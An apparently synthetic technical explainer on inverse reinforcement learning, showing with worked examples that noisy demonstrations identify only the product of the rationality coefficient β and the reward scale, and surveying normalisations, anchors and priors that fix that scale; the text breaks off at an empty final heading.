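# Identifying the rationality temperature and reward scale from stochastic demonstrations

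## Noisy choice, reward and the rationality coefficient

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out what an agent wants by watching what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward, which is a number that scores each outcome, and a computer searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts from behaviour, such as recordings of a person driving, and looks for a reward that would explain it. The usual motivation is that people often find a task like walking or driving easy to do but hard to write down as a formula (Gleave and Toyer, 2022, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

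People also make mistakes, and if an observer assumes a perfect demonstrator, a single mistake can rule out the true reward. Most researchers therefore assume that people choose noisily, favoring better options but sometimes picking worse ones. In the standard version, the probability of an option grows exponentially with its reward, and the rationality coefficient β sets how steeply. The person picks at random when β = 0 and nearly always picks the best option when β is very large. The observer usually knows neither the reward nor β, and the choice probabilities depend only on their product.

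### Rewards and the value of an action

Suppose a person uses arrow keys to steer a small robot across a grid with two rows and three columns. The robot starts in the bottom left corner, and its charging dock is in the bottom right. A rug that the person would rather keep clean lies between them. The robot's position is the state, and a key press is an action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Here a key press always moves the robot where the person meant it to go. More generally, an action only sets the probabilities of the next state. The whole set-up is called a Markov decision process.

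Moving into the dock earns 10 and ends the trip, moving onto the rug earns −5, and any other move earns −1. A discount factor γ, here 0.9, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward one step away by 0.9, a reward two steps away by 0.81, and so on.

The value Q of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted rewards that follow. Those later rewards depend on what the person does next, so researchers write Q* for the value of an action if the best actions follow it. From the starting corner, pressing "right" takes the robot over the rug and is worth −5 + 0.9 × 10 = 4. Pressing "up" takes it round the rug in four moves and is worth −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 × 10 = 4.58. Going round is slightly better, so a perfect player would always do it, but a real person probably wouldn't when the two values are this close.

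### The choice rule

Take a single choice first, with nothing after it. Under the rule that Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply to many kinds of human behaviour, a person picks option a with probability

P(a) = exp(βr(a)) / Σ exp(βr(b)),

where r(a) is the reward of a and the sum runs over all the options b. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing P(a) by P(b) cancels it, and taking the logarithm leaves

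log [P(a) / P(b)] = β(r(a) − r(b)).

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a against b. It is something an observer can estimate by counting how often the person picks a rather than b, and the identity ties it to a difference in reward. Only differences matter here, so adding 100 to every reward changes nothing. The odds between a and b also stay the same whatever else is on offer. For a choice between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0, the rule gives:

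| β | Probability of picking reward 1 | Probability of picking reward 0 | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 5 |

A person with β = 1 gets this choice wrong more than a quarter of the time, and a person with β = 5 gets it wrong about once in 150 tries.

The rule goes back to R. Duncan Luce, who published *Individual Choice Behavior* in 1959. A memorial note from Decision Science News describes the ratio rule that follows from Luce's axiom, in which each option has a positive strength and is chosen with probability equal to its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths. The coefficient β appears only when the strength is written as exp(βr).

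Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form from an agent who settles for a good enough reward. They fix how far the agent falls short of the best reward on average, then take the most random set of choice probabilities consistent with that shortfall. This gives the rule above, with a lower β for a larger shortfall.

Jeon and colleagues' main point is that the formula covers much more than demonstrations. To use it, an observer needs the set of options the person had and a way to translate each option into robot behaviour. Someone who watches two recorded routes and prefers one has chosen from a set of two. Someone who demonstrates a route has chosen, without seeing a list, from all possible routes. Someone who hits the off switch has chosen the route so far followed by standing still over letting the robot finish. Jeon and colleagues treat spoken instructions, physical corrections, and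 praise or punishment in the same way. To combine several kinds of feedback, they multiply the probabilities, which assumes that the pieces are independent once the reward is fixed, and they allow each piece its own coefficient. They also point out that the observer never sees an implicit set of options and may get it wrong, which would spoil the inference.

### Choices that follow one another

In the grid, the immediate reward of a key press leaves out most of what matters, so another value has to replace r(a). Researchers use two such values, and the resulting models are easy to confuse.

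The Boltzmann-rational model uses Q*. In state s the person picks action a with probability

P(a | s) ∝ exp(βQ*(s, a)),

where ∝ means "proportional to". Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work with this form. Their coefficient stands for the observer's "degree of confidence" in the expert's ability to choose well. In the robot example the two values differ by 0.58, so the person goes round the rug with probability 0.64 if β = 1 and 0.95 if β = 5.

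There is something odd about this person, who plans each move as if no more slips will follow, then slips again on the next one. The maximum-causal-entropy model is more consistent. It replaces Q* with a soft value:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s, a))

P(a | s) = exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s)))

Here E is the average over possible next states s′, and the sum runs over the actions available in s. These equations describe a person who maximises reward plus a bonus for entropy, which measures how random the choices are. The bonus is weighted by the temperature τ = 1/β. In a state with two actions worth 1 and 0, a person with β = 1 picks the better action 73% of the time, which earns 0.73 on average. The entropy adds 0.58, so the soft value is 1.31, compared with 1 for an ordinary maximum. With β = 5 the soft value is barely above 1.

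The Boltzmann-rational person judges a move by the single best way to continue. The maximum-causal-entropy person knows that their later choices will be random too, so they value a state more if it has several good ways forward.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) illustrates the difference with three routes from A to B that have the same total reward. At A the traveller can take route 3 or a road that later forks into routes 1 and 2. A Boltzmann-rational traveller sees two equally good roads and chooses each with equal probability, so route 3 gets 50% and the others 25% each. In the maximum-entropy model each route gets a third because, without discounting, the fork's soft value is (log 2)/β higher than a single road's, which doubles the odds of heading towards it, whatever β is. As β grows, the soft value approaches the ordinary maximum,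 but in an exact tie like this one the two models give different probabilities at every β.

Ziebart and colleagues think the 50-25-25 answer is a defect, partly because the same three routes get different probabilities on the way back from B to A. They also tested both models on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. On held-out trips, the maximum-entropy model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 77.3% for the Q* model. The difference is real but small, and it concerns only taxi routes. Both formulas in their paper make the probability of a route proportional to the exponential of its reward, with no coefficient, so β is implicitly 1.

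Causal entropy is a later refinement. Maximising the entropy of whole routes works on a road map, where a turn always leads to the same street. Gleave and Toyer explain that when outcomes are uncertain, it biases the modelled person towards risky actions, because chance outcomes also make the route more random. Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the person's own choices. The two versions are the same when each action has only one possible outcome.

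Economists reached the same equations without assuming any mistakes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a model in which every action carries an extra payoff that the person sees and the observer doesn't, and the person always picks the action with the best total. If the hidden payoffs follow a bell-like Gumbel distribution, the choices look exactly like the softened ones above, and the spread of the payoffs plays the part of τ. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that nobody can tell this explanation from the entropy one by observing behaviour. "Rationality" is therefore a slightly loaded name, because a low β might mean a careless person or a careful one with reasons that the observer can't see.

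### A warning about letters

Papers in this field use β for different and even opposite things. Jeon and colleagues use it for the rationality coefficient. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) divides Q* by β, which makes β the temperature. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, multiply Q* by β but still call it a temperature parameter. Rawat and Rust use β for the discount factor, as does Kang.

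The letter α is also used for both quantities. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), α is the rationality coefficient, as it is for Ramachandran and Amir. In *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024), α is the temperature, and the expert becomes perfect as α goes to 0. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) avoid the clash in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by writing c for the coefficient. A symbol is a temperature if choices become more random as it grows, and a rationality coefficient if they become more reliable.

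### Likelihood and identifiability

To infer a reward, the observer runs the choice rule backwards. The data are a list of states and the actions that the person took in them. For a candidate reward the observer works out the policy it would produce, then multiplies together the probabilities of all the choices the person actually made:

L(r, β) = Π P(a | s).

This product is the likelihood of the candidate. Suppose the person starts from the corner ten times and presses "up" first on eight of them, and the observer knows everything about the grid except the person's penalty p for the rug, which is added to the usual penalty for a move. Going up is worth 4.58 and going right is worth 8 − p. If β = 1, p = 4 makes "up" 64% likely, and the likelihood of those ten first moves is 0.0037. Raising p to 4.81 makes "up" 80% likely and raises the likelihood to its maximum, 0.0067, so 4.81 is the maximum-likelihood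 estimate. If β were 5, the estimate would be 3.70.

Ramachandran and Amir estimate a probability for each reward instead of choosing one, because several quite different rewards often explain the same behaviour. They multiply a prior, the probability of each reward before seeing any data, by the likelihood to get the probability of each reward given the data. They don't do the same for the rationality coefficient. In a footnote, they acknowledge that the probabilities should strictly depend on it too, but they treat it as just a parameter because that is simpler.

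Ten thousand trips would give a better estimate than ten, but some questions would stay open however many trips there were. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely under the assumed model. From unlimited data, the observer would learn only the exact probability of every action in every state that the person visits, so the reward is identifiable only if no other reward leads to the same policy. Skalse and Abate divide all possible rewards into groups that produce the same policy and call this division the ambiguity of the model. An observer can find the right group but can't determine which reward in it is the person's.

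Many different rewards usually produce the same behaviour. In a single choice, rewards of 1 and 0 give the same behaviour as rewards of 101 and 100. The problem is worse in a sequence of choices. With 6 states and 4 actions in each, there are 24 rewards to find, but the policy gives only 18 independent numbers because the four probabilities in each state must add up to one.

Rawat and Rust set β = 1 in the maximum-causal-entropy model and define the reward of each action as the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. The soft value of every state is then log 1 = 0, so future states don't affect the choice, and the model reproduces the person's behaviour perfectly. This works for any person, whatever they want. But this reward is not the true one, and it can predict the wrong route if the way the robot moves changes.

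## Why behaviour reveals only the product of rationality and reward

An observer who knows neither a person's reward r nor their rationality coefficient β can learn only the product βr from behaviour. For any positive number k, the pair (kr, β/k) gives every action in every state the same probability as (r, β). For example, if one person has ten times the reward of another and one-tenth the β, no amount of observation can tell them apart.

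### The proof

For a single choice the proof is one line:

P(a) = exp((β/k) · kr(a)) / Σ exp((β/k) · kr(b)) = exp(βr(a)) / Σ exp(βr(b)).

Multiplying every reward by a positive k multiplies every policy's discounted total by k, so the best policy stays the best and Q* becomes kQ*. Dividing a Boltzmann-rational person's β by k cancels this factor, as before. On the trip around the rug, doubling all the rewards turns the values 4 and 4.58 into 8 and 9.16. A person with β = 0.5 would then go round the rug 64% of the time, just like a person with β = 1 and the original rewards.

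The maximum-causal-entropy model needs more care, because β appears inside the soft value as well as in the choice rule. An induction on the number of moves left does the job. Let Vₙ(s) be the soft value of state s with n moves left, and let V₀ = 0, since nothing follows the last move. Write a tilde over the same quantities for the new pair (kr, β/k). Suppose that Ṽₙ = kVₙ in every state, which is true for n = 0. With one more move to go,

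Q̃ₙ₊₁(s, a) = kr(s, a) + γE[kVₙ(s′)] = kQₙ₊₁(s, a)

Ṽₙ₊₁(s) = (k/β) log Σ exp((β/k) · kQₙ₊₁(s, a)) = kVₙ₊₁(s).

So if the claim holds for n moves, it also holds for n + 1, and therefore for any number of moves. The person picks an action with probability exp((β/k)(kQ − kV)), and k cancels again. The same result holds for a task that never ends if γ is below 1, because Vₙ then converges as n grows.

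A demonstrator maximises reward plus τ times entropy, where τ = 1/β. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant k and dividing β by k multiplies both terms by k, so the optimal policy stays the same.

The proof does not depend on how the environment works or on the discount factor. The same cancellation occurs in the standard noisy model of games, where the other players' choices also affect the values.

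A better model of noise is unlikely to avoid the problem. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves a result about models that assign choice probabilities to every reward. If the probabilities vary continuously with the reward and don't depend on its scale, the model predicts the same behaviour for every reward. Shrinking a reward gradually towards zero changes only its scale, so the probabilities stay the same. By continuity, they must therefore equal the probabilities for a reward that is zero everywhere. A continuous model that predicts different behaviour for different rewards must let the reward's scale affect how random the choices look, so an unknown amount of noise can be confused with an unknown reward scale.

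The result does not cover perfect optimisation, because the optimal choice jumps when two options tie. It also does not cover a model in which noise grows in proportion to the stakes, because that model treats zero as a special case. Skalse and Abate find such a model somewhat unnatural, though it would fit a person who slips as often with large sums as with small ones. Scale would be even harder to learn from that person's choices, because they would not depend on it.

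### A two-step example

Suppose a person in state s0 can take action L, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, or action R, which gives no reward and leads to state s1. In s1, one action gives a reward of 2 and the other gives 0, and both end the task. Rewards are not discounted.

In the maximum-causal-entropy model with β = 1, the soft value of s1 is log(e² + e⁰) = 2.127, so R is worth 2.127 and L is worth 1. The log-odds of R against L are 1.127, so the person picks R with probability 0.755.

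Halving the rewards and doubling β changes the soft value of s1 to ½ log(e² + e⁰) = 1.063 and the value of L to 0.5. The difference is 0.563, and multiplying it by β = 2 gives the same log-odds of R as before, 1.127. If the rewards halve but β stays at 1, the soft value of s1 is log(e + 1) = 1.313, the log-odds fall to 0.813, and the probability of R falls to 0.693.

| Reward for L | Rewards in s1 | β | P(R), maximum causal entropy | P(R), Boltzmann-rational | P(better action in s1), both models |
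|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 0 | 1 | 0.755 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| 0.5 | 1 and 0 | 2 | 0.755 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| 0.5 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.622 | 0.731 |

The last row shows that changing the reward scale changes behaviour if β stays fixed. An observer who knew that β was 1 could tell the first person from the third, but one who didn't know β could explain the third person's choices equally well with the original rewards and β = 0.5.

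### What unlimited data settles

The log-odds between two actions equal β times the difference in their values. With enough data, an observer knows all of these products, and dividing one by another cancels β. The observer can therefore learn the relative sizes of the differences in value, as well as the ranking of the actions. Suppose someone picks A, B and C with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The log-odds of A against B and of B against C are both 1, so the person prefers A to B by as much as B to C. Their rewards could be 2, 1 and 0 with β = 1, or 200, 100 and 0 with β = 0.01.

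Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that recovering the relative sizes of reward differences from choices depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and that many alternatives to the exponential rule would not reveal these sizes. If the person's mistakes follow some other pattern, dividing one set of log-odds by another gives a precise number that doesn't measure the ratio of the reward differences.

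More data of the same kind never helps with the scale. Every choice the person makes is equally probable under (r, β) and (kr, β/k), so

L(kr, β/k) = L(r, β)

for ten choices or ten million. If the best estimate is a reward of 1 for L and 2 for the prize in s1, with β = 1, then a whole curve of other estimates is exactly as good. A Bayesian observer fares no better, since any opinion about where on the curve the person sits comes from the prior and the data never change it.

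Watching the same person in other environments doesn't help separate rationality from reward scale either. The factor k cancels in each environment, so it cancels in the product of their likelihoods. In the robot example, the observer could separate the two because they already knew that the dock was worth 10.

### Rewards in units of noise

The same problem arises in economics, where the single-choice rule is called the logit model. For a commuter choosing between bus and train, the modelled part of each option's payoff, or utility, is a weighted sum of things like travel time and fare. The random part is the payoff that only the commuter sees. Bierlaire explains in *Note on the scale parameter* that the model multiplies the weighted sum by a scale parameter μ, which corresponds to β and is large when the random part has a small variance. If w is the weight on travel time, only the product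 μw affects the choice probabilities. Economists usually normalise the model by setting μ = 1, then estimate the weights. Bierlaire warns that μ still exists even though the data can't identify it, and that this matters most when applying the model to a specific situation.

Suppose the fitted model gives a minute of travel a weight of −0.05 and a euro of fare a weight of −0.20. A minute is worth 25 cents, or 15 euros an hour, whatever the true μ is, because μ cancels from the ratio. The weight of −0.05 is harder to interpret on its own. With μ = 1, the random part of each utility has a standard deviation of about 1.28, so 26 extra minutes count for as much as one standard deviation of everything the analyst failed to measure. A weight of −0.10 in another city might mean that people there dislike travelling more, or that the unmeasured factors vary less.

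Sequences of choices, like single choices, reveal only the product of rationality and reward, because economists' models of sequences rest on the same soft value equations. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, review models of how people choose routes and plan their days, and list choosing a scale among the conditions for interpreting a fitted logit model in terms of utilities or the value of time. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, write that the scale of the reward and the temperature are "not separately identified". They set τ = 1 and report all rewards in the resulting units.

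In these units a reward of 3 means three times the person's own temperature. It isn't three of anything that another person would recognise.

### The other ambiguity

Behaviour leaves open the timing of rewards as well as their scale. In the two-step example, we can subtract 1 from both rewards in s1, making them 1 and −1, and add 1 to the reward for R, so that the person gets part of the prize in advance. With β = 1, the soft value of s1 falls from 2.127 to 1.127, but the extra reward for R makes up the difference, so R is still worth 2.127. The value of R is also unchanged for every other β.

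This is an example of potential shaping. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state, with zero for the end of the task, and replace the reward by

r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s).

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the observer knows β, exactly two kinds of change to the reward leave behaviour the same under both the Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy models. One is potential shaping, which adds amounts that cancel along any route, apart from a starting amount that no choice affects. The other is possible when the reward depends on where an action happens to lead. The person only cares about the average reward, so if an action leads to one of two places with equal chance, rewards of 4 and 0 for the two places give the same behaviour as 2 and 2.

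Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for all the rewards that fit a maximum-causal-entropy policy when the reward depends only on the state and action:

r(s, a) = τ log P(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

Here v can be any function of the state, and it is the soft value under the reward it produces. Setting v to zero and τ to 1 gives the log-probability reward that Rawat and Rust describe. The formula separates the two ambiguities, since changing v moves rewards between states and multiplying both τ and v by k rescales the whole reward. The two-step example has five unknowns, the four rewards and β, but behaviour determines only two numbers, the probabilities at s0 and s1. This leaves v(s0), v(s1) and the scale undetermined.

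Cao and colleagues also show that observing a person act on the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, removes the additive freedom except for a constant. Suppose that in a second environment someone locks the door to s1, so that R simply ends the task. With the original rewards, R gives 0 and L gives 1, and a person with β = 1 picks R 27% of the time. With the advance payment, R gives 1 and the person picks it half the time, so this one new environment separates the two rewards. Halving the original rewards and doubling β still gives 27%, so the new environment does not separate β from the reward scale.

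Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a condition that a computer can check. Write the formula for the reward once for each environment and set the two versions equal. For every state and action this gives

v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] − v₂(s) + γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)] = τ(log P₂(a | s) − log P₁(a | s)).

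Each state has two unknowns, its soft values v₁ and v₂ in the two environments. The left-hand side depends only on how the environments work, so the observer can write down its coefficient matrix before seeing any behaviour. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank of this matrix is one less than the number of unknowns. If part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of anyone's actions, the condition fails however many experts the observer watches.

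τ multiplies the entire right-hand side, so doubling τ doubles the solution. Adding a third environment adds more equations with the same τ on the right. The reward can be recovered "up to a constant", as these papers claim, only if the observer already knows τ. Cao and colleagues state this assumption, but someone who reads only the abstract could easily think that enough environments also determine the scale.

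When someone uses the inferred reward to compare two policies, the shaping ambiguity cancels out but the scale ambiguity remains. Van der Laan and colleagues show that the log-probability reward gives the right difference in value between any two policies in the same environment, even though it gets the individual rewards wrong. In the two-step example with β = 1, this reward is −1.408 for L, −0.281 for R and −0.127 for the better action in s1. Always choosing L earns −1.408, and going right and then taking the better action earns −0.408. The difference is 1, which is the true difference between earning 2 and earning 1. For the person with half the rewards and β = 2, the true difference is 0.5, but the log-probability reward is unchanged and still gives 1.

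The unknown reward scale also makes it hard to choose a policy cautiously. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, note that the set of rewards compatible with an expert's behaviour is unbounded, even if the observer knows the expert's policy exactly. A designer might want the policy that minimises worst-case regret in a new environment. But multiplying a reward by k multiplies the regret by k, so any policy with positive regret under some compatible reward has unbounded worst-case regret. Averaging over all compatible rewards with equal weight fails too, since the integral diverges. The designer has to limit the size of the reward first, for example to values between −1 and 1, and cannot infer that limit from the expert's behaviour.

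### Random and perfect choice

At either extreme of β, even the relative sizes disappear.

When β = 0, a person would behave the same way whatever their reward. In a single choice between two options, that behaviour is a coin flip. In the maximum-causal-entropy version of the two-step example, however, the probability of R approaches two thirds as β falls towards 0, because two of the three equally likely routes go through s1. A careful person who likes both options in a single choice equally would also choose each half the time. An observer who sees log-odds of zero knows that β times the difference in reward is zero, but can't tell which of the two is zero.

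At the other extreme, a person who always picks the best option reveals only a ranking. In the two-step example, this person goes right and takes the reward of 2, and would do the same whether L's reward were 1.99 or −50. Only noisy choices show how close the rewards are, so an observer can learn more from an imperfect person than from a perfect one. Skalse and colleagues prove a version of this for comparisons between recorded routes, where unlimited noisy comparisons with a known β determine the reward more precisely than unlimited perfect ones.

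With finite data, the problem arises even when the person isn't perfectly rational. If two options differ by 10 in scaled reward, the person picks the worse one about once in 22,000 choices. A thousand choices would probably contain no mistakes, so the observer couldn't tell a difference of 10 from one of 20.

A perfect chooser's decisions can still reveal the relative sizes of rewards if the options include gambles. Suppose they rank A above B above C, and have no preference between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 30% chance of A and a 70% chance of C. Then B's reward lies 30% of the way from C's to A's. Skalse and colleagues show that the full set of such preferences determines the reward up to positive scaling and a form of shaping, apart from rewards for moves the person could never make. The scale remains undetermined, and it is hard to see what the true scale would be, because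 doubling all the rewards describes exactly the same preferences and there is no noise to measure them against.

### Negative rationality and the simplest explanation

The proof needed k to be positive. If β can be negative, the pair (−r, −β) fits a single choice as well as (r, β) does, because the two minus signs cancel. With β positive, (r, β) describes a person who usually picks what they like, while (−r, −β) describes a person with the opposite tastes who usually picks what they dislike.

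In the maximum-causal-entropy model the same swap works for whole sequences, because the soft value changes sign along with the reward. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the swap can change the choices. Flipping the signs in the two-step example gives L a reward of −1 and the actions in s1 rewards of −2 and 0. Q* still assumes that the best action follows, so R now has a value of 0. A person with β = −1 prefers the lower value and picks R only 27% of the time, whereas the original person picked it 73% of the time. To match the original choices exactly, the person with β = −1 must also plan as if the worst action follows. Researchers avoid this ambiguity by requiring β to be positive, which is a sensible assumption about people, but they could not have learned it from the choices.

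Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, take this further by dropping the exponential rule. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which can be any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the full policy and looks for a pair (p, R) that produces it.

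Without further assumptions, any reward is consistent with the observed behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the observed policy. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a machine does to serve the person, its regret would be at least half the maximum possible under some reward that fits the behaviour.

The obvious reply is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something, and find three simple pairs that are useless:

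- a planner that always outputs the observed policy, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that grabs the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing whatever the person does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that grabs the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

Any pair that fits can be run to produce the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three pairs is just the policy plus a few lines of code, so its complexity is within a small constant of the simplest pair's, provided the programming language isn't contrived.

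The other half of the argument is that the pair we would call correct is much more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture and give reasons for it but no proof. One reason is that a sensible account of a person has to include the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for things, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree across cultures about what counts as a mistake, and sometimes disagree with their own earlier judgement. Finally, thinkers have long searched for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour and have not found one.

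These reasons for thinking the correct pair is complex are weaker than they look, because the policy is complex too, and what matters is which needs the longer program. If human brains produce behaviour by pursuing goals with imperfect planning, the shortest program for the policy might contain the goals and the planner as separate parts. The three useless pairs would then be slightly longer than the correct one, since they would have to include it. A slight difference can matter quite a lot, because a standard simplicity prior halves the probability for each extra bit, so twenty extra bits would give odds of about a million to one. However, the correct pair also allows someone to work out how biased the person is in every situation. If there is no short way to compute that from the policy alone, the correct pair must carry extra information and can't be the shortest.

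A second objection is that the same argument would show that simplicity is useless in physics, which nobody believes. Physicists explain events with laws and starting conditions, and one could always replace these with a "law" that lists everything that happens. The comparison is fair up to a point, but physicists mostly want predictions, and an observer who only wanted to predict a person could stop at the policy. A machine that acts for someone has to extract the reward and maximise it, so two explanations with identical predictions can lead it to take opposite actions.

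The sign problem is the most convincing part of the paper because it doesn't rely on the conjecture. If (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that flips the sign of the reward it is given and then applies p. The second pair takes at most a few extra symbols to write, and which of the two is shorter can depend on the programming language. Two cancelling minus signs are harmless in a physics theory, but here a machine that used one reward would give people what they want, and a machine that used the other would do the reverse.

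Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about rewards or planners that can't be learned from behaviour. The exponential rule with a positive β is one such assumption. It rules out planners that seek the lowest reward and, unless the choices are completely random, the planner that ignores its reward. It doesn't rule out a close relative of the second useless pair, since the log-probability reward also rewards people for doing what they do anyway. It also doesn't determine the scale of the reward, but Armstrong and Mindermann don't consider this a problem, because rescaling a reward doesn't change which outcomes a person prefers.

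## What extra information fixes the scale

Researchers often report a value for β, but choices alone reveal only the scaled reward βr, so they have to add something else to get one. People call all such additions "fixing the scale", but there are four kinds. A normalisation is a convention about the size of the reward, and an anchor is a fact about it. A prior or a bound expresses what the observer believed about the size beforehand. Lastly, a model's equations can distinguish (r, β) from (kr, β/k), sometimes unintentionally.

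### What β means in each case

The commuter who chose between bus and train had scaled weights of −0.05 for a minute of travel and −0.20 for a euro of fare. The simplest normalisation sets β = 1 and keeps these weights, so β carries no information about the commuter.

Another convention gives the weights unit length, so that their squares add up to 1. The length of (−0.05, −0.20) is 0.206, so β becomes 0.206 and the weights become −0.243 and −0.970. This β does not measure the commuter's rationality alone, because it also depends on the units. If the analyst records travel time in hours instead of minutes, the weight on time becomes −3, the length becomes 3.007, and β rises almost fifteenfold to 3.007, even though the commuter's behavior is the same.

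With an anchor, β has a unit. If a euro is worth one unit of reward to the commuter, then β is 0.20 per euro, whether time is measured in minutes or hours. In cents, the same β is 0.002 per euro cent, so a value of β is meaningless without its unit. Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, make the general point that β comes in units of inverse utility. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about language models that play games.

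A bound on the rewards sets a minimum for β but no maximum. Suppose the observer believes that all rewards lie between −1 and 1, so that no two can differ by more than 2. If the log-odds between two options are 5, β must be at least 2.5. β could also be 500, if the two rewards differ by only 0.01.

A prior gives a definite answer, but the answer depends on the observer's uncertainty. Suppose unlimited data show that β times the reward difference between two options is 4, and the observer's prior makes the logarithms of β and the reward difference independent and normal with mean 0. If both logarithms have the same standard deviation, the best guess is β = 2 and a reward difference of 2. If the standard deviation for β is three times as large, the best guess is β = 3.48 and a reward difference of 1.15, because the observer was less sure about β and so its estimate moves further from its prior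 median of 1. When both standard deviations are 1, β remains uncertain by a factor of about two either way.

### Estimating β against a known reward

Suppose a person picks the better of two options 80 times out of 100, and an observer knows that this option is worth 1 more to them than the other. The log-odds of the choice, log(80/20) = log 4, equal β times the reward difference of 1, so β = log 4, or about 1.39.

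With more than two options, the observer needs the likelihood. Let cᵢ be the option that the person picked on occasion i. With r known, the logarithm of the likelihood depends only on β:

ℓ(β) = Σᵢ [βr(cᵢ) − log Σ exp(βr(b))],

where the inner sum runs over the options b. The derivative of the second term is the average reward that the model predicts, ΣP(b)r(b), so

dℓ/dβ = Σᵢ [r(cᵢ) − ΣP(b)r(b)].

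At the best estimate of β, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to β is zero, so the average reward the person earned equals the average reward the model predicts. The second derivative is minus the variance of the predicted reward, summed over the occasions. It is negative unless the options are equally good on every occasion, so at most one value of β makes the first derivative zero.

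If three options are worth 2, 1 and 0, the predicted average is 1 when β = 0, 1.58 when β = 1, 1.85 when β = 2 and 1.99 when β = 5. We therefore estimate β = 1 for a person who earns 1.58 on average.

The estimate of β depends only on the average reward, so it can hide a poor fit. A person who picks the best option 57.5% of the time, picks the middle one 42.5% of the time and never picks the worst one also earns 1.58 on average. Their estimated β is also 1, although the model then predicts that they pick the worst option 9% of the time.

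The same condition works for sequences of choices. In the Boltzmann-rational model, Q* replaces r, and the observer compares the average Q* of the chosen actions with the average that the model predicts in the same states. In the maximum-causal-entropy model, the soft values change with β, which complicates the derivative. But if each action has only one possible outcome and there is no discounting, the probability of a route is proportional to the exponential of β times its total reward, so the observer can treat each route as a single option. The three routes in the two-step example have total rewards of 1, 2 and 0, so the averages above apply to it unchanged.

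In the example with three options, a person who never makes a mistake earns an average of 2. The model predicts less than 2 for every finite β, so the likelihood keeps rising as β grows and the estimate is infinite. An imperfect person can easily get an infinite estimate too. In ten choices between two options whose rewards differ by 1, a person with β = 5 makes no mistakes 94% of the time, and even a person with β = 1.39 makes none about 11% of the time. Ten correct choices out of ten show only that β is at least 1.05, with 95% confidence. A person who earns less than random choice would gets a negative estimate, or 0 if the observer requires β not to be negative.

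The precision of the observer's estimate of β depends on the questions. For two options that differ by d, the standard error is roughly 1/√(n·d²·p(1 − p)), where n is the number of choices and p is the probability of choosing the better option. With d = 1 and p = 0.8, the standard error is 0.79 after 10 choices, 0.25 after 100 and 0.08 after 1,000. Very easy questions reveal little about β because the person almost never makes a mistake, and very hard ones reveal little because the choices are nearly random whatever β is. The most informative difference is about 2.4/β, at which the person chooses the better option 92% of the time.

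In practice, knowing the reward is the hard part. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, give people a reward function and ask them to act as if it were their own. The resulting β applies to people's real goals only if they try as hard for an assigned goal as for one they care about. Paying people is the usual alternative.

### Games with money payoffs

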